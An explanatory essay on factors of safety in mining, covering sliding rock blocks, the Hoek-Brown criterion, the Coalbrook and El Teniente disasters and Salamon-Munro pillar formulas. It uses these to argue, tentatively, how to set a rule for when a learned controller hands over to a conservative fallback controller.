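# Factors of Safety in Mining as a Model for When Learned Controllers Should Hand Over to a Conservative Fallback

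## What a factor of safety is, and what a handover rule must decide

A factor of safety is the estimated strength of a structure divided by the estimated load on it. Engineers use it when they must commit to a design before they know exactly how strong the structure is or how much it will have to carry. They apply it to bridges, boilers and aircraft parts and, in mining, to the walls of open pits and the coal pillars that hold up the roof underground. At 1, the estimated load equals the estimated strength and the engineer expects failure. At 2, the structure would reach that point if the load turned out to be twice its estimate, or the strength half its estimate. People have presumably always built houses a bit stronger than necessary, but the explicit number is fairly recent. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, traces the earliest recorded use of the term to an 1858 mechanics manual by W.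 J. M. Rankine, and mentions a German railway engineer who recommended a factor of 2 for tension in the 1860s.

A factor of safety is awkward to apply in mining because engineers can't test a hillside until it fails and then mine it. A steelmaker can pull sample bars until they break and expect the next bar to be much the same. Mining engineers have to estimate strength from small samples and records of past collapses, then add a margin.

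Engineers face a similar problem when they let a *learned controller* run a machine, because they cannot test it in every situation either. A learned controller's behaviour comes from training on data or simulation rather than from an explicit design rule. A common precaution is to add a *fallback controller*, which is simpler, more conservative and ideally verified, and which takes over when the learned controller is no longer allowed to act. The engineers must then choose a *handover rule*, the condition under which control passes to the fallback. If the rule triggers too late, the fallback cannot save the machine, and if it triggers too early, the learned controller is used so rarely that there was little point in training it. The comparison between choosing this rule and choosing a factor of safety is an argument, not established doctrine in either field, and parts of it may fail.

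### A block on an inclined joint

A slab of rock weighing 1,000 kilonewtons (about 100 tonnes) might rest on a joint, a natural crack, that slopes at 35 degrees towards an open pit. The load is the part of the slab's weight that acts down the slope, which is 1,000 × sin 35°, or 574 kN.

For the strength, the engineer needs a *failure criterion*, a formula giving the combinations of stress at which a material fails. The usual one for a joint is the Mohr-Coulomb rule:

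shear strength = cohesion + normal stress × tan(friction angle)

Shear strength here is the sliding stress that each unit of area can resist. Cohesion is the part of it that remains when nothing presses the two faces together, for instance because minerals have cemented them. Normal stress is the pressure across the joint, and the friction angle fixes how much resistance each unit of pressure adds. (With no cohesion and no water, a block starts to slide when the slope gets as steep as the friction angle.) Multiplying by the contact area turns stresses into forces, and the factor of safety is then

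F = (cohesion × area + weight × cos(slope) × tan(friction angle)) / (weight × sin(slope))

If the joint has an area of 20 m², a cohesion of 20 kilopascals and a friction angle of 30 degrees, cohesion contributes 400 kN of resistance and friction 473 kN. Dividing the total of 873 kN by the driving force of 574 kN gives a factor of safety of 1.52. A factor of 1.3 is generally enough for a low slope that need not stand for long, and engineers usually prefer 1.5 for a slope beside a major highway, so this slab looks fine.

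Two ordinary changes are enough to make the slab slide. If water enters the joint at the pressure of a one-metre column, it pushes up on the slab with about 200 kN. This reduces the friction but not the force pulling the slab downslope, so the factor drops to 1.32. If the cohesion is also half of what the samples suggested, the factor is 0.97 and the slab slides into the pit.

*Limit Equilibrium* (Eberhardt, 2017) lists several of the formula's assumptions for the textbook sliding block: the block is rigid, the rock is impermeable, and all forces pass through the block's centre, so it can slide but not topple. A rock mass with cracks in every direction has no single joint to test, which is why mining engineers also have other criteria, such as Hoek-Brown.

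### The same factor, different risks

The *probability of failure* is the chance that the true load exceeds the true strength, given the uncertainty in both. To estimate it, an engineer replaces each input with a distribution, samples from all of them many times, and counts how often the factor of safety is below 1.

Rocscience's *Factor of safety and probability of failure*, a chapter of notes for practising rock engineers, does this for a real slope 60 metres high at Sau Mau Ping in Hong Kong. Across 5,000 draws of friction angle, cohesion, crack position, water depth and earthquake shaking, the factor averaged 1.34 with a standard deviation of 0.23, and ranged from 0.61 to 2.33. It fell below 1 in 6.4% of draws. According to the chapter, such a risk may be acceptable in an open pit, where only trained miners have access, but is unacceptable in the long term above a crowded district like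 Kowloon. The tolerable risk therefore depends on who is below the slope, which the formula for the factor of safety does not include.

How the spread matters is easiest to see in a case with a closed formula. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-547*, a technical letter, covers the case where strength and load are both lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow the bell curve. The logarithm of the factor then follows the bell curve too, and

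probability of failure = Φ(−ln m / s)

where m is the median factor, s is the standard deviation of its logarithm, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The quantity ln m / s is what the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers call the reliability index: the number of standard deviations between the middle of the distribution and failure.

| Median factor | Log standard deviation | Probability of failure |
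|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 2.1% |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 15.5% |
| 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.4% |
| 2.25 | 0.4 | 2.1% |

A design with a factor of 1.3 and well-known inputs is about a fifth as likely to fail as one with a factor of 1.5 and an ordinary spread. The last row shows the effect of poorly known inputs. When the spread doubles, the engineer has to square the factor to keep the same risk.

Real projects show roughly the same thing. Lacasse, Nadim and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Assessment and Management for Geotechnical Design of Offshore Installations*, reproduce a chart that three practitioners compiled from more than 75 dams, slopes and retaining structures, sorted by the quality of the engineering. On the chart, a factor of 1.5 corresponds to annual failure probabilities from one in ten million to one in a hundred, and a factor of 1.3 to probabilities from one in ten thousand to one in two. Much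 of the chart rests on judgement, and Lacasse and colleagues warn against reading design values off it, but ranges this wide are hard to attribute to judgement alone. They also quote J. M. Duncan, who argued in *Factors of Safety and Reliability in Geotechnical Engineering* (2000) for adding simple probability calculations to routine work. Duncan called it "not logical" that regulation and tradition often attach the same factor to cases with very different uncertainties.

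### Variability and ignorance

The spread s combines two kinds of uncertainty that call for different remedies. The first, which engineers call aleatory, is natural variability. The friction angle differs from place to place along a joint, and some years are wetter than others. The second, which they call epistemic, is ignorance. Ten samples give only a rough estimate of the average friction angle, and the formula may omit something.

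More data reduce only the epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the friction angle scatters by 5 degrees from sample to sample. The standard error of the average is 1.25 degrees after 16 tests and about 0.6 after 64, but the scatter is still 5 degrees. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* gives the example of wind on a building, where longer records improve the engineer's knowledge of the wind's statistics but do not make the wind less variable. It also concludes that a probability of failure based on incomplete data should not be treated as a single exact number. The 6.4% at Sau Mau Ping, for example, depends on a crack-depth spread that the analyst chose arbitrarily and an earthquake figure that came from local wisdom.

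The two kinds of uncertainty are less distinct than their names suggest. The friction angle at a given spot under a hillside has a fixed value, and it counts as random only because nobody has drilled there. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, therefore call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. Machine-learning researchers borrowed the two terms and use them even more loosely. *Rethinking aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty* objects that the field now applies them to many distinct quantities, and that this has left methods with weak foundations. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition is the useful one for setting a margin, because it classifies uncertainty by whether an engineer can see a way to reduce it.

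When ignorance does shrink, the safety margin can usually shrink too. Lacasse and colleagues compare thirty years of operating an offshore platform to a thirty-year test of a prototype, after which the same calculated factor corresponds to a lower risk. Toxicology provides an exception. Regulators divide a dose that was harmless in animals by safety factors, commonly 10 for the step from animals to people and another 10 for unusually sensitive people. In *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, Clausen and Cantwell (2007) point out that better knowledge might show people to be far more sensitive than rats to some substance, in which case the factor should go up.

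### Why engineers keep the factor

If the probability of failure carries more information than the factor of safety, there is a case for dropping the factor altogether. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, an older structural engineering paper, takes nearly that position. It argues that the factor is a statistical distribution, that no single value of it means much, and that the probability of failure should replace it.

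Hansson gives the best-known reply. By standard accounts, a safety factor compensates for five sources of failure: loads higher than foreseen, material worse than foreseen, imperfect theory of the failure mechanism, unknown mechanisms, and human error. Probability distributions can describe the first two. The other three are possible errors in the calculation, and it is hard to see how a calculation could correct for its own chance of being wrong.

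Even the first two are difficult, because failure happens in the tail of the distribution, where there are hardly any data. For a factor of safety with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the chance of falling below 1 is about 4 in 10,000 if the distribution is normal, but about 3 in 100,000 if it is lognormal. The two curves look nearly identical through the middle, where the test results are, so an engineer can't tell from a modest set of tests which one to use.

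A Bayesian can address this problem by also assigning a probability to the model being wrong. Vrouwenvelder's *Reliability based structural design* (2014) holds that such an approach should in principle account for all the uncertainties, but observes that practice still adds other safeguards, such as robustness design and quality assurance. A small calculation suggests why. Suppose an engineer computes a failure chance of one in a million, but allows a 1% chance that the model has missed the mechanism that matters, in which case the chance of failure is 50%. The total is then about 0.5%, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% that somebody guessed. The result is coherent, but it isn't much more scientific than a safety factor of 1.5. Doorn and Hansson's *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* treats the two tools as complements, with probabilities most useful for setting priorities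 and comparing safety measures.

A factor of safety is not automatically cautious. Clausen and Cantwell construct a case in which the highest harmless dose of a substance is statistically estimated to lie between 0.148 and 33.2 milligrams per kilogram. The customary factor of 10 gives a safe limit of 0.4, which is laxer than the low end of that range. They conclude that a judgment of "sufficiently safe" is always provisional.

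The idea also applies beyond structures. *Generalizing the safety factor approach* (Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson, 2006) found engineers and toxicologists struggling with the same issues (variability versus ignorance, the tails of distributions, and the risks that precautions create), with no sign that the two disciplines had discussed them with each other. *Safety Factors and Exposure Limits* (Hansson, 2010) defines the factor broadly enough for both, as the largest burden that people believe a system can take without damage, divided by the largest burden they allow, where the burden need not be a force.

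### A cart, a wall and a handover rule

Suppose a driverless cart in a warehouse is rolling towards a wall at 5 metres per second under a learned controller. The fallback controller only applies the brakes fully, which slows the cart by 2.5 metres per second every second. The *operating limits* are the states that the system must never leave. Here, the cart must stay at least 2 metres from the wall.

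Braking from 5 metres per second takes 5 metres. So at that speed, every position 7 metres or more from the wall belongs to the *recoverable set*, the states from which the fallback can still keep the system within its operating limits. Computing this set takes one line of arithmetic for a cart but is a hard problem for an aircraft.

Handing over at 7 metres would be too late, though, because the computer checks the distance only at intervals and the brakes take a moment to engage. Suppose these two delays add up to 0.4 seconds. In the worst case, the learned controller accelerates throughout that time at the motor's maximum of 1 metre per second squared. The cart then covers 2.1 metres, reaches 5.4 metres per second, and needs 5.8 metres to stop instead of 5. Together these effects add 2.9 metres to the distance required, so the latest point for a handover is 9.9 metres from the wall.

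Strength in rock corresponds here to what the fallback can still recover from, which is the room left after subtracting the 2-metre limit and the stopping distance. Load corresponds to what can happen before the fallback takes effect, which is the 2.9 metres. Strength divided by load gives a factor of safety for the handover, and it equals 1 at 9.9 metres. An engineer who wants a factor of 1.5 hands over at 11.4 metres.

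A factor of 1.5 is only just enough for a wet floor. If the brakes slow the cart at only 2 metres per second squared, it needs 11.4 metres to stop, which uses up the whole margin. If the brake pads are also worn, the cart crosses the limit, much as the slab did when it had both water and weak cohesion.

The ratio also depends on how it is calculated, a problem mining engineers will recognise. It would be just as reasonable to divide the total distance available before the limit (9.4 metres) by the total distance needed to stop (7.9 metres), which gives 1.18 for the same handover point. The abstract *Utilization of Factor of Safety in Geotechnical Solutions* (2016) reports this problem in ordinary design work, where a single case yields a wide range of defensible factors. A factor is meaningful only when the method of calculating it is given. For distances, an additive margin may be more natural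 anyway; Hansson notes that air traffic rules keep aircraft apart by a minimum distance rather than a ratio.

The closest precedent for a handover rule is the advice that drivers stay three seconds behind the car ahead. Clausen and Cantwell treat this advice as a safety factor that combines reaction times, typical brakes and the wish to arrive soon into one quantity that a driver can count aloud. A handover rule similarly combines several considerations into one quantity, which a computer measures.

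The 2.9 metres in the cart example came from the motor's maximum acceleration, with no assumption about how well the learned controller drives. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, likewise recommend trusting the learned part as little as possible and guarding it at run time with simpler components that engineers can verify. The resulting rule is conservative because it interrupts an excellent controller at 11.4 metres, just as it would a terrible one. A designer who wants to hand over later has to claim that the learned controller won't accelerate towards walls, and the load then depends on controller behaviour that the designer doesn't fully know.

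### Safety reserves in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have used the language of safety factors before, for a somewhat different purpose. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, starts from the observation that standard training minimises *risk*, the average loss over a known distribution of cases. Safety, on Varshney's definition, also requires reducing epistemic uncertainty about harmful outcomes, and average loss on the training data does not capture that. One of the remedies is a "safety reserve". Let θ stand for whatever the designer doesn't know, such as how the cases met in use will differ from the training data. Let R(h, θ) be the risk of model h if θ is the truth, and R*(θ) the risk of the best model that someone who knew θ could have chosen. The designer then picks h to keep the worst-case ratio

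max over θ of R(h, θ) / R*(θ)

small, or else the worst-case difference. The ratio corresponds to a safety factor and the difference to a safety margin.

This approach resembles margin-based design in that the designer prepares for the worst plausible θ rather than the average one. It matches the factor of safety itself less closely. The numerator and denominator are both losses, so neither corresponds to strength, and a ratio of 1 means that the model is as good as possible, whereas for a slope it means collapse. The approach also guides the choice of a model before use, but does not determine when a running machine should stop relying on that model.

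For that, Varshney has a separate strategy, "safe fail", whose main example is the reject option: a classifier declines to answer when its confidence is low and passes the case to a person. The usual trigger is closeness to the decision boundary, where the model switches from one answer to another. Varshney warns that this trigger breaks down in regions with no training data, because the boundary's position there reflects the model's built-in assumptions and distance from it means little. A case unlike any in the training data can therefore lie far from the boundary and look safe. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, extend the scheme to physical machines and add that calling in a person works only when there is time. At the scale of milliseconds, the only options left resemble a train's dead man's switch, which stops operations in a reasonable manner. These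 papers treat reserves and safe fail as separate strategies, but the proposed correspondence uses a reserve to decide when the safe-fail mechanism activates.

More recent work has clarified the difficulty more than resolved it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) contrasts the 5% error rate considered excellent on a well-known image-recognition benchmark with the failure rates below one in a billion that safety standards make possible for critical subsystems, and judges that statistical learning alone essentially cannot close the gap. It advises that a self-driving car slow down and leave more space when it encounters something unfamiliar. This raises the factor of safety as uncertainty grows, which is consistent with the lognormal table. But the car must first recognize that something is unfamiliar, and the National Academies also report that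 existing methods have difficulty telling whether the training data cover a new input.

The cart's rule has a version of this problem too, because it takes the distance to the wall as given. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that in many systems it is hard to build a guard that perceives its surroundings without using machine learning itself. If a neural network supplies the 11.4 metres, the check is subject to some of the same uncertainty about learned systems that it was meant to guard against.

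## The Hoek-Brown criterion: estimating the strength of rock that cannot be tested whole

The slab in the earlier example slid on a single joint, and an engineer can shear a sample of a joint in a laboratory. A pit wall several hundred metres high contains thousands of joints, and no press is big enough to crush a representative piece of it. Laboratories test drill cores instead, typically 50 millimetres across. An intact core comes from the solid rock between the joints, so it is far stronger than the wall. Even in solid rock, larger specimens break at lower stresses because they are more likely to contain a serious flaw.

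The Hoek-Brown criterion, which the engineers Evert Hoek and E. T. Brown published in 1980, starts from the strength of the core and reduces it according to what a geologist sees in the exposed rock.

### The formula and its inputs

At any point underground, the surrounding rock squeezes hardest in one direction and least in another. Engineers call the largest of these stresses σ1 and the smallest σ3. The criterion gives the σ1 at which the rock fails for each value of σ3. Hoek and Brown (2018), in *The Hoek–Brown failure criterion and GSI*, write its general form as

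σ1 = σ3 + σci × (mb × σ3/σci + s)^a

with

mb = mi × exp((GSI − 100) / (28 − 14D))

s = exp((GSI − 100) / (9 − 3D))

a = 1/2 + (exp(−GSI/15) − exp(−20/3)) / 6

Two of the inputs come from crushing cores: σci is the strength of the intact rock without sideways pressure, and mi governs how quickly that strength grows as sideways pressure increases. The other two describe the rock mass. The *Geological Strength Index* (GSI) ranges from 100 for rock without joints down to about 5 for sheared, crumbling schist. The *disturbance factor* D ranges from 0 to 1 and accounts for damage from blasting and from the rock relaxing after miners remove the load on it.

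The parameter s represents the strength that remains with no sideways pressure, mb represents how much such pressure strengthens the rock, and a adjusts the shape of the curve, mostly for very poor rock. In undamaged rock without joints, s is 1 and the unconfined strength is σci. As GSI falls, s shrinks exponentially.

A geologist assigns GSI by eye, finding the place on a chart that best matches the exposed face and reading off a range of values. One axis of the chart describes how blocky or broken up the rock is, and the other describes the condition of the joint surfaces, which may be rough and fresh or smooth and coated with clay. Hoek and Brown meant this as a first estimate, for engineers to improve with site investigation and measurements of how the tunnel or slope behaves.

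### One judgement against a factor of 1.3

Suppose the cores have a strength of 100 megapascals (1 MPa is roughly the weight of 100 tonnes on a square metre), the blasting did no damage, and the geologist assigns a GSI of 50. Then s is 0.0039 and a is 0.506. At an exposed face σ3 is zero, so the strength is 100 × 0.0039^0.506, or 6.0 MPa. The joints make the rock 94% weaker than the cores. If the stress on the face is 4.6 MPa, the factor of safety is 1.3.

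| GSI | D | Unconfined strength | Factor of safety at 4.6 MPa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 10.7 MPa | 2.3 |
| 50 | 0 | 6.0 MPa | 1.3 |
| 40 | 0 | 3.3 MPa | 0.7 |
| 50 | 1 | 1.5 MPa | 0.3 |

If a geologist rates the same face at a GSI of 40 instead of 50, an acceptable design becomes one that should already have failed. Near the middle of the scale, each point of GSI changes the unconfined strength by about 6%, so an overestimate of four and a half points is enough to eliminate the 1.3 factor of safety. In the lognormal model from the previous section, a GSI with a standard deviation of five points gives this design a 19% probability of failure, even if the engineer knows everything else exactly.

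By contrast, laboratories can measure the strength of intact rock. Hoek and Brown show that two statistical methods, fitted to the same tests on a limestone, give intact strengths of 114.5 and 116.2 MPa, a difference of 1.5%. Better curve-fitting is useful, but here it improves the input that was already good.

The strength estimate is most sensitive to GSI when the rock is unconfined. If mi is 20 and the rock is under a sideways pressure of 5 MPa, about what 200 metres of overlying rock would produce, the strength is 46 MPa at GSI 50 and 39 MPa at GSI 40. The same ten-point drop in GSI lowers the strength by 16% instead of 45%, because pressure locks the blocks together and the state of the joints matters less. A mistaken GSI is therefore most dangerous near exposed faces, where people work.

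The last row of the table also needs care, because Hoek and Brown describe applying D to the entire rock mass as a common error that produces an extremely conservative design. In a badly blasted tunnel, D is 1 at the wall and falls to zero within two or three metres. Behind the benches of a very large open pit, it falls to zero over about 30% of the slope height. The engineer has to judge both the depth and the severity of the damage, and the strength formula has no term for depth.

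GSI estimates can vary widely even after extensive sampling. At Chuquicamata, a Chilean copper mine with a pit about a kilometre deep, geologists logged 185 kilometres of core and mapped 195 kilometres of benches. Their GSI values for the main granodiorite, which has an intact strength of 110 MPa, ranged from 29 to 63, with a mean of 46. With D at zero, that range corresponds to unconfined strengths from 1.8 to 14 MPa. Much of this spread must be real variation from place to place, which partly averages out over a large slope, so the spread overstates the error in the mean. But the mean for the mine is not much help for a small excavation, which depends on the rock in one spot.

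A handover rule can fail because of the same kind of mistake, as the cart's did on the wet floor. In both cases it would be reasonable to work on the least certain input before debating whether the factor should be 1.3 or 1.5.

### Four decades of corrections

Hoek and Marinos (2007), in *A brief history of the development of the Hoek-Brown failure criterion*, mention that an equation identical to Hoek and Brown's from 1980 had described the failure of concrete as early as 1936. Hoek and Brown's contribution was to connect the equation to things a geologist could observe. Some of the original relationships were based on samples from a single mine, Bougainville in Papua New Guinea, where the rock is a very strong andesite (about 270 MPa) with clean, rough joints. They intended the criterion for tunnels and caverns, where the surrounding rock is under pressure from all sides.

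Engineers had few alternatives, so they soon applied the criterion to other kinds of rock and other structures. By 1988 they were using it for slopes, where it gave optimistic results for shallow failures because rock near the surface is loose and poorly confined. Hoek and Brown responded with a separate, lower set of strengths for "disturbed" rock. Engineers then applied the criterion to very poor rock, where the problem was that the original curve gave even badly broken rock some tensile strength. A modified version in 1992 introduced the exponent a and set that tensile strength to zero.

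The modified criterion was too conservative for better rock, so in 1994 and 1995 Hoek and colleagues combined the two versions, switching between them at a fixed rock quality. They also introduced the Geological Strength Index (GSI), because the older rating system they had relied on worked badly in very poor rock. They dropped the disturbed category, which had lowered the strength by one row of a table, because it now seemed too arbitrary, and left users to make their own allowance for damage. In 2002, a re-examination of the whole criterion brought damage back as the factor D and derived new equations for the other parameters.

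The 2018 edition changes little in the equations. It adds a limit on tension, which the criterion doesn't otherwise cover. The ratio of compressive to tensile strength in intact rock is roughly 0.81 × mi + 7, so rock with an mi of 20 is about 23 times weaker in tension than in compression. Most of the rest is guidance on use, including the warning about D.

Engineers found and fixed errors in both directions, which is encouraging. But in 1988 and again in 1992, the corrections came after the criterion was already in use. People were designing slopes with it when its developers recognised that it overestimated rock strength in slopes. A criterion corrected through use is less reliable for new kinds of structure than for those engineers have built many times.

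The corrections also depend on *back-analysis*, which means working out rock strength from structures that have already failed or stood. Hoek and Brown regard it as the only way to validate the method and its inputs. Coal-mining engineers went further and fitted a strength formula directly to collapsed pillars. At Chuquicamata, mine staff and consultants compared a computer model based on the criterion with the measured movement of more than a thousand reflecting targets on sensitive parts of the pit. The model agreed acceptably with the measurements around an underground conveyor chamber, and the mine used the model to plan adjustments to the chamber's supporting cables.

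Sometimes the comparison shows that the designers were too cautious. The Ingula hydroelectric scheme in South Africa has a machine hall 26 metres wide, almost 400 metres underground, in layers of mudstone and siltstone. Measurements at an older sister project had suggested that such rock, when tightly confined, behaves almost as if it had no joints. The designers were reluctant to enter a GSI of 100 and chose 70. Near the end of excavation, they revised their models using measured movements, and the results indicated that 100 had been right. The formula for unconfined strength gives a value more than five times higher at 100 than at 70. An error like this doesn't cause a collapse, so it is found only if someone goes back and checks, and many projects have presumably paid for support they didn't need without anyone finding out.

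A correct warning does not guarantee a sufficient design either. For the Driskos tunnel in northern Greece, Hoek and Paul Marinos estimated GSI along the route and predicted that the worst section might close by around 10% of its diameter. The ground there deformed badly, and the installed steel ribs, bolts and sprayed concrete could not hold it, so the builders had to add tensioned cables.

### Rock the criterion does not fit

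The criterion treats the rock mass as a uniform material, equally strong in every direction. This is reasonable only if the rock contains many blocks and several sets of joints. Hoek and Brown calculate that with joints half a metre apart, the face of a ten-metre square tunnel shows about 400 blocks, which is enough. With joints two metres apart, it shows 25 or fewer, and the likely failure is a single block dropping out or sliding, so the engineer should go back to calculations like the one for the slab. The criterion can apply to the same rock at one scale but not at another. With joints three metres apart, a slope 100 metres high shows about 1,000 blocks along a 100-metre length, but a 15-metre bench in that slope shows only about 25 along 15 metres.

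The formula has no term for the number of blocks, so it returns a strength for the bench just as it does for the slope. An engineer has to know from some other source that the bench result is meaningless. Varshney described a similar problem for classifiers given inputs far from their training data.

Where clay separates the pieces of rock, as in many faults, Hoek and Marinos recommend the Mohr-Coulomb rule with laboratory values instead of the Hoek-Brown criterion. The criterion also stops applying at very high confinement, where rock flows rather than breaks, once the ratio of σ1 to σ3 falls to about 3.4.

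The most substantial published criticism concerns hard, brittle rock with few joints. Kaiser and colleagues studied highly stressed pillars deep underground and concluded that the standard equations reduce the strength too much when such rock is confined. They proposed replacing the constants 28 and 9 with larger ones. In later work they attributed much of the underestimation to how engineers use rock classifications, such as applying GSI where it isn't suitable or grouping together laboratory specimens that failed in different ways. Bewick and colleagues found that sorting specimens by type of failure can make the conventional approach usable for rock with a GSI of 65 or more.

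Hoek and Brown accept such modifications as legitimate, and cite Ingula as evidence that engineers do underestimate the strength of confined rock. But they say users should establish the range over which modified equations hold, and not adopt them "simply because they appear to be new or interesting". That is sound advice, though the original criterion would have failed the same test in the 1980s, when engineers applied it to slopes.

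Another complaint is that GSI is subjective. Hoek and Marinos report that many engineers had asked for a version they could measure from core or exposed rock. They said work on this was under way, but that it should keep the geological reasoning behind the chart. At two underground powerhouses in Japan, Cai and colleagues estimated GSI quantitatively and found that the predicted strengths and stiffnesses, and their scatter, generally agreed well with field tests. Measuring GSI would make two geologists more likely to agree on its value, but it wouldn't show that the equation linking GSI to strength is right for the rock they are assessing.

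### Rockbursts and El Teniente

A *rockburst* is a sudden, violent failure in which stressed rock releases stored energy and throws material into a tunnel. The Hoek-Brown criterion does not predict rockbursts because it only compares the stress at a point with the largest stress that the rock there can bear. Whether overstressed rock deforms slowly or fails violently depends on how quickly it loses strength and how much energy the surrounding rock releases into the break. The formula has no terms for these factors, for time, or for shaking from a fault that slips elsewhere. Hoek and Brown say that GSI is not applicable even to spalling, a milder process in which slabs split off the walls of a tunnel in solid rock.

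On 31 July 2025 a rockburst killed six contract workers at El Teniente in Chile, the world's largest underground copper mine, owned by the state company Codelco. That October, Mining Technology (2025) reported preliminary findings presented by Codelco's chairman, Máximo Pacheco. The most probable cause was a vertical unloading of the rock, due to changes in the mine's geometry and interaction between its cavities. The mine was designed for seismic events up to magnitude 1.5, and this one measured 4.3. Each unit of magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so the event released roughly 16,000 times the energy of the largest event the mine was designed for.

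These findings fit the argument about static criteria, but they do not test Hoek-Brown. They concern cavities and seismic energy, not a fault in a strength formula. The criterion can account for part of the danger of unloading, because rock loses strength as the pressure on it falls (in the earlier example, from 46 MPa to 6 MPa). But it does not predict that the result would be a magnitude 4.3 event on a particular afternoon, and a larger factor of safety on the static strength would not have addressed that either.

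Sources disagree on whether there was any warning. Pacheco said investigators had found no smaller movements beforehand. According to Vera's *Accidente fatal en El Teniente* (2026), the mining regulator, Sernageomin, ordered 12 corrective measures and concluded that Codelco had activated no preventive actions. Codelco replied that the technical conclusions contained inaccuracies. The most detailed account of the regulator's report is *Nine months after El Teniente disaster* (2026), from the World Socialist Web Site, an openly partisan outlet. It reports that an indicator of seismic event frequency had dropped below its normal band on four of the five days before the accident, and that operational reports on the morning of the accident noted high seismicity. An unusually quiet spell would fit Pacheco's statement, but high seismicity that morning is harder to reconcile with it.

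Labour inspectors made the narrower criticism that Codelco lacked a complete written procedure for using seismic warnings to decide whether to stop work, according to inspection records reported in *Chilean copper miner Codelco, contractors fined after deadly mine collapse* (Madry, 2026). Codelco has appealed the fine and says its seismic alert system was active on the day of the collapse. When a strength calculation can't predict a hazard, a rule for handing over control provides most of the available protection. If the inspectors are right, the mine had the measurements for such a rule but no complete rule.

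A year after the accident, prosecutors had still not established its cause, according to T13's *A un año de la tragedia en El Teniente* (2026). Codelco has since widened the zones it monitors for seismic activity. In August 2026 it also suspended development and construction at Andes Norte, a deep new section of the mine, while its engineers were still trying to understand how the rock was behaving. La Prensa Austral's *Codelco suspende operaciones en proyecto de El Teniente por riesgos sísmicos profundos* (2026) reported that six months of analysis had identified an emerging seismic phenomenon unlike the risks the company had known and managed at El Teniente.

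## Coal pillars: a safety factor fitted to past collapses

Unlike a pit wall, underground coal mines give engineers thousands of similar structures to study, some of which have already collapsed. In a bord-and-pillar mine, miners drive a grid of roadways (bords) through the seam and leave square pillars of coal between them to hold up the rock above. Wider pillars are safer, but they leave more coal in the ground, so a higher factor of safety means less coal to sell. A disaster prompted South African engineers to learn how to set that factor from the record of past collapses.

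### Coalbrook

The Coalbrook mine in the Free State took fifty years to reach an output of about 500,000 tonnes a year. In the early 1950s it won contracts to supply two power stations and had to produce over 3 million. *Are our mines safe?* (van der Merwe, 2010) reports that no formula for pillar strength existed at the time. Managers relied on experience, and they got the extra coal by cutting into existing pillars and taking more coal from the roof.

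The mine first ran an experiment in an area called Section 10, where miners raised the height of the workings to as much as 6.1 metres. Nothing happened during three months of observation, so the mine extended the practice. But those three months provided almost no evidence that the pillars were safe. Making a pillar taller weakens it, yet even a very weak pillar seldom fails immediately. *Lessons From Coalbrook* (van der Merwe, 2013) gives the average age at failure of the collapsed pillars from that era as 8.2 years.

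On 28 December 1959 pillars in the old part of Section 10 collapsed, and the blast of displaced air injured one person. The mine didn't report it, and an inspector who visited two weeks later saw no signs of instability. On the afternoon of 21 January 1960, miners heard cracking from Section 10 and withdrew. Two managers went down, found it quieter, and sent crews back in to repair the ventilation walls. At about seven that evening the noise returned, and by twenty past seven the whole eastern part of the mine had collapsed, killing 437 people. Estimates of the collapsed area range from two to three square kilometres.

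The same lecture gives factors of safety for Coalbrook, calculated with the formula developed in response to the disaster. The pillars of the 1930s, 2.4 metres high, had a factor of about 1.7, while pillars of the same width mined to 5.5 metres had a factor of about 1.0. Around 1955 an adviser named Steart had recommended a height of 2.9 metres and leaving more than 60% of the coal in place, which would have given a factor of 2.5.

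### Fitting a formula to 27 collapses

In 1963 Miklos Salamon and A. H. Munro began a statistical study of South African pillars, which they published in 1967. The study covered 27 collapsed cases and 98 standing ones. A case qualified only if the pillars had failed rather than the roof or floor, the layout was reasonably regular, and the panel (a block of workings with its own set of pillars) was at least as wide as it was deep.

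For the load they used the *tributary area*, which assumes that each pillar carries all the rock directly above itself and above its share of the surrounding roadways. With a pillar width w, a roadway width B and a depth H, all in metres, the load in megapascals is

load = 0.025 × H × (w + B)² / w²

The 0.025 is the pressure that each metre of overlying rock adds. For the strength they assumed a simple form, in which h is the pillar's height:

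strength = k × w^α × h^β

They then looked for the constants that best explained which pillars had collapsed. If the formula were perfect, every collapsed pillar would have a calculated factor below 1 and every standing pillar a factor above 1. Real data are messier, so Salamon and Munro assumed that the calculated factors of collapsed pillars scatter around 1 in a lognormal distribution, with a standard deviation σ in the logarithm. Any choice of k, α, β and σ then gives each case a likelihood:

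- for a collapsed pillar with calculated factor F, the height of the lognormal curve at F, which is exp(−(ln F)² / 2σ²) / (F σ √(2π));
- for a standing pillar, Φ(ln F / σ), the chance that a pillar with that calculated factor holds.

The *maximum-likelihood method* multiplies these numbers over all the cases and searches for the constants that make the product largest. A collapsed pillar with a calculated factor of 1.5 pulls the fitted strength down, and a standing pillar with a factor of 0.8 pulls it up. Salamon and Munro's answer was

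strength = 7.176 × w^0.46 / h^0.66

with a σ of 0.16, so that about two thirds of collapses should have calculated factors between 0.85 and 1.17.

The formula has no terms for cracks, chemistry or how coal breaks. In the same years, Z. T. Bieniawski crushed large specimens of coal underground instead of fitting a formula to past collapses. His formula, 4.3 × (0.64 + 0.36 × w/h), starts from a much weaker material. The gap may be due to how the load was estimated. The tributary-area method ignores the ability of stiff overlying rock to bridge between stronger supports, so it tends to overstate the load on a pillar. If the loads used in the fit were overstated, the fitted formula overstates pillar strength too. The two errors cancel as long as engineers use the fitted strength with the tributary-area load. Van der Merwe, in *New Strength Formula for Coal Pillars in South Africa*, warns that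 they stop cancelling when someone computes a more realistic, lower load with a numerical model and divides the old strength by it. The calculated safety factor is then higher than the real one, because the strength is still overstated.

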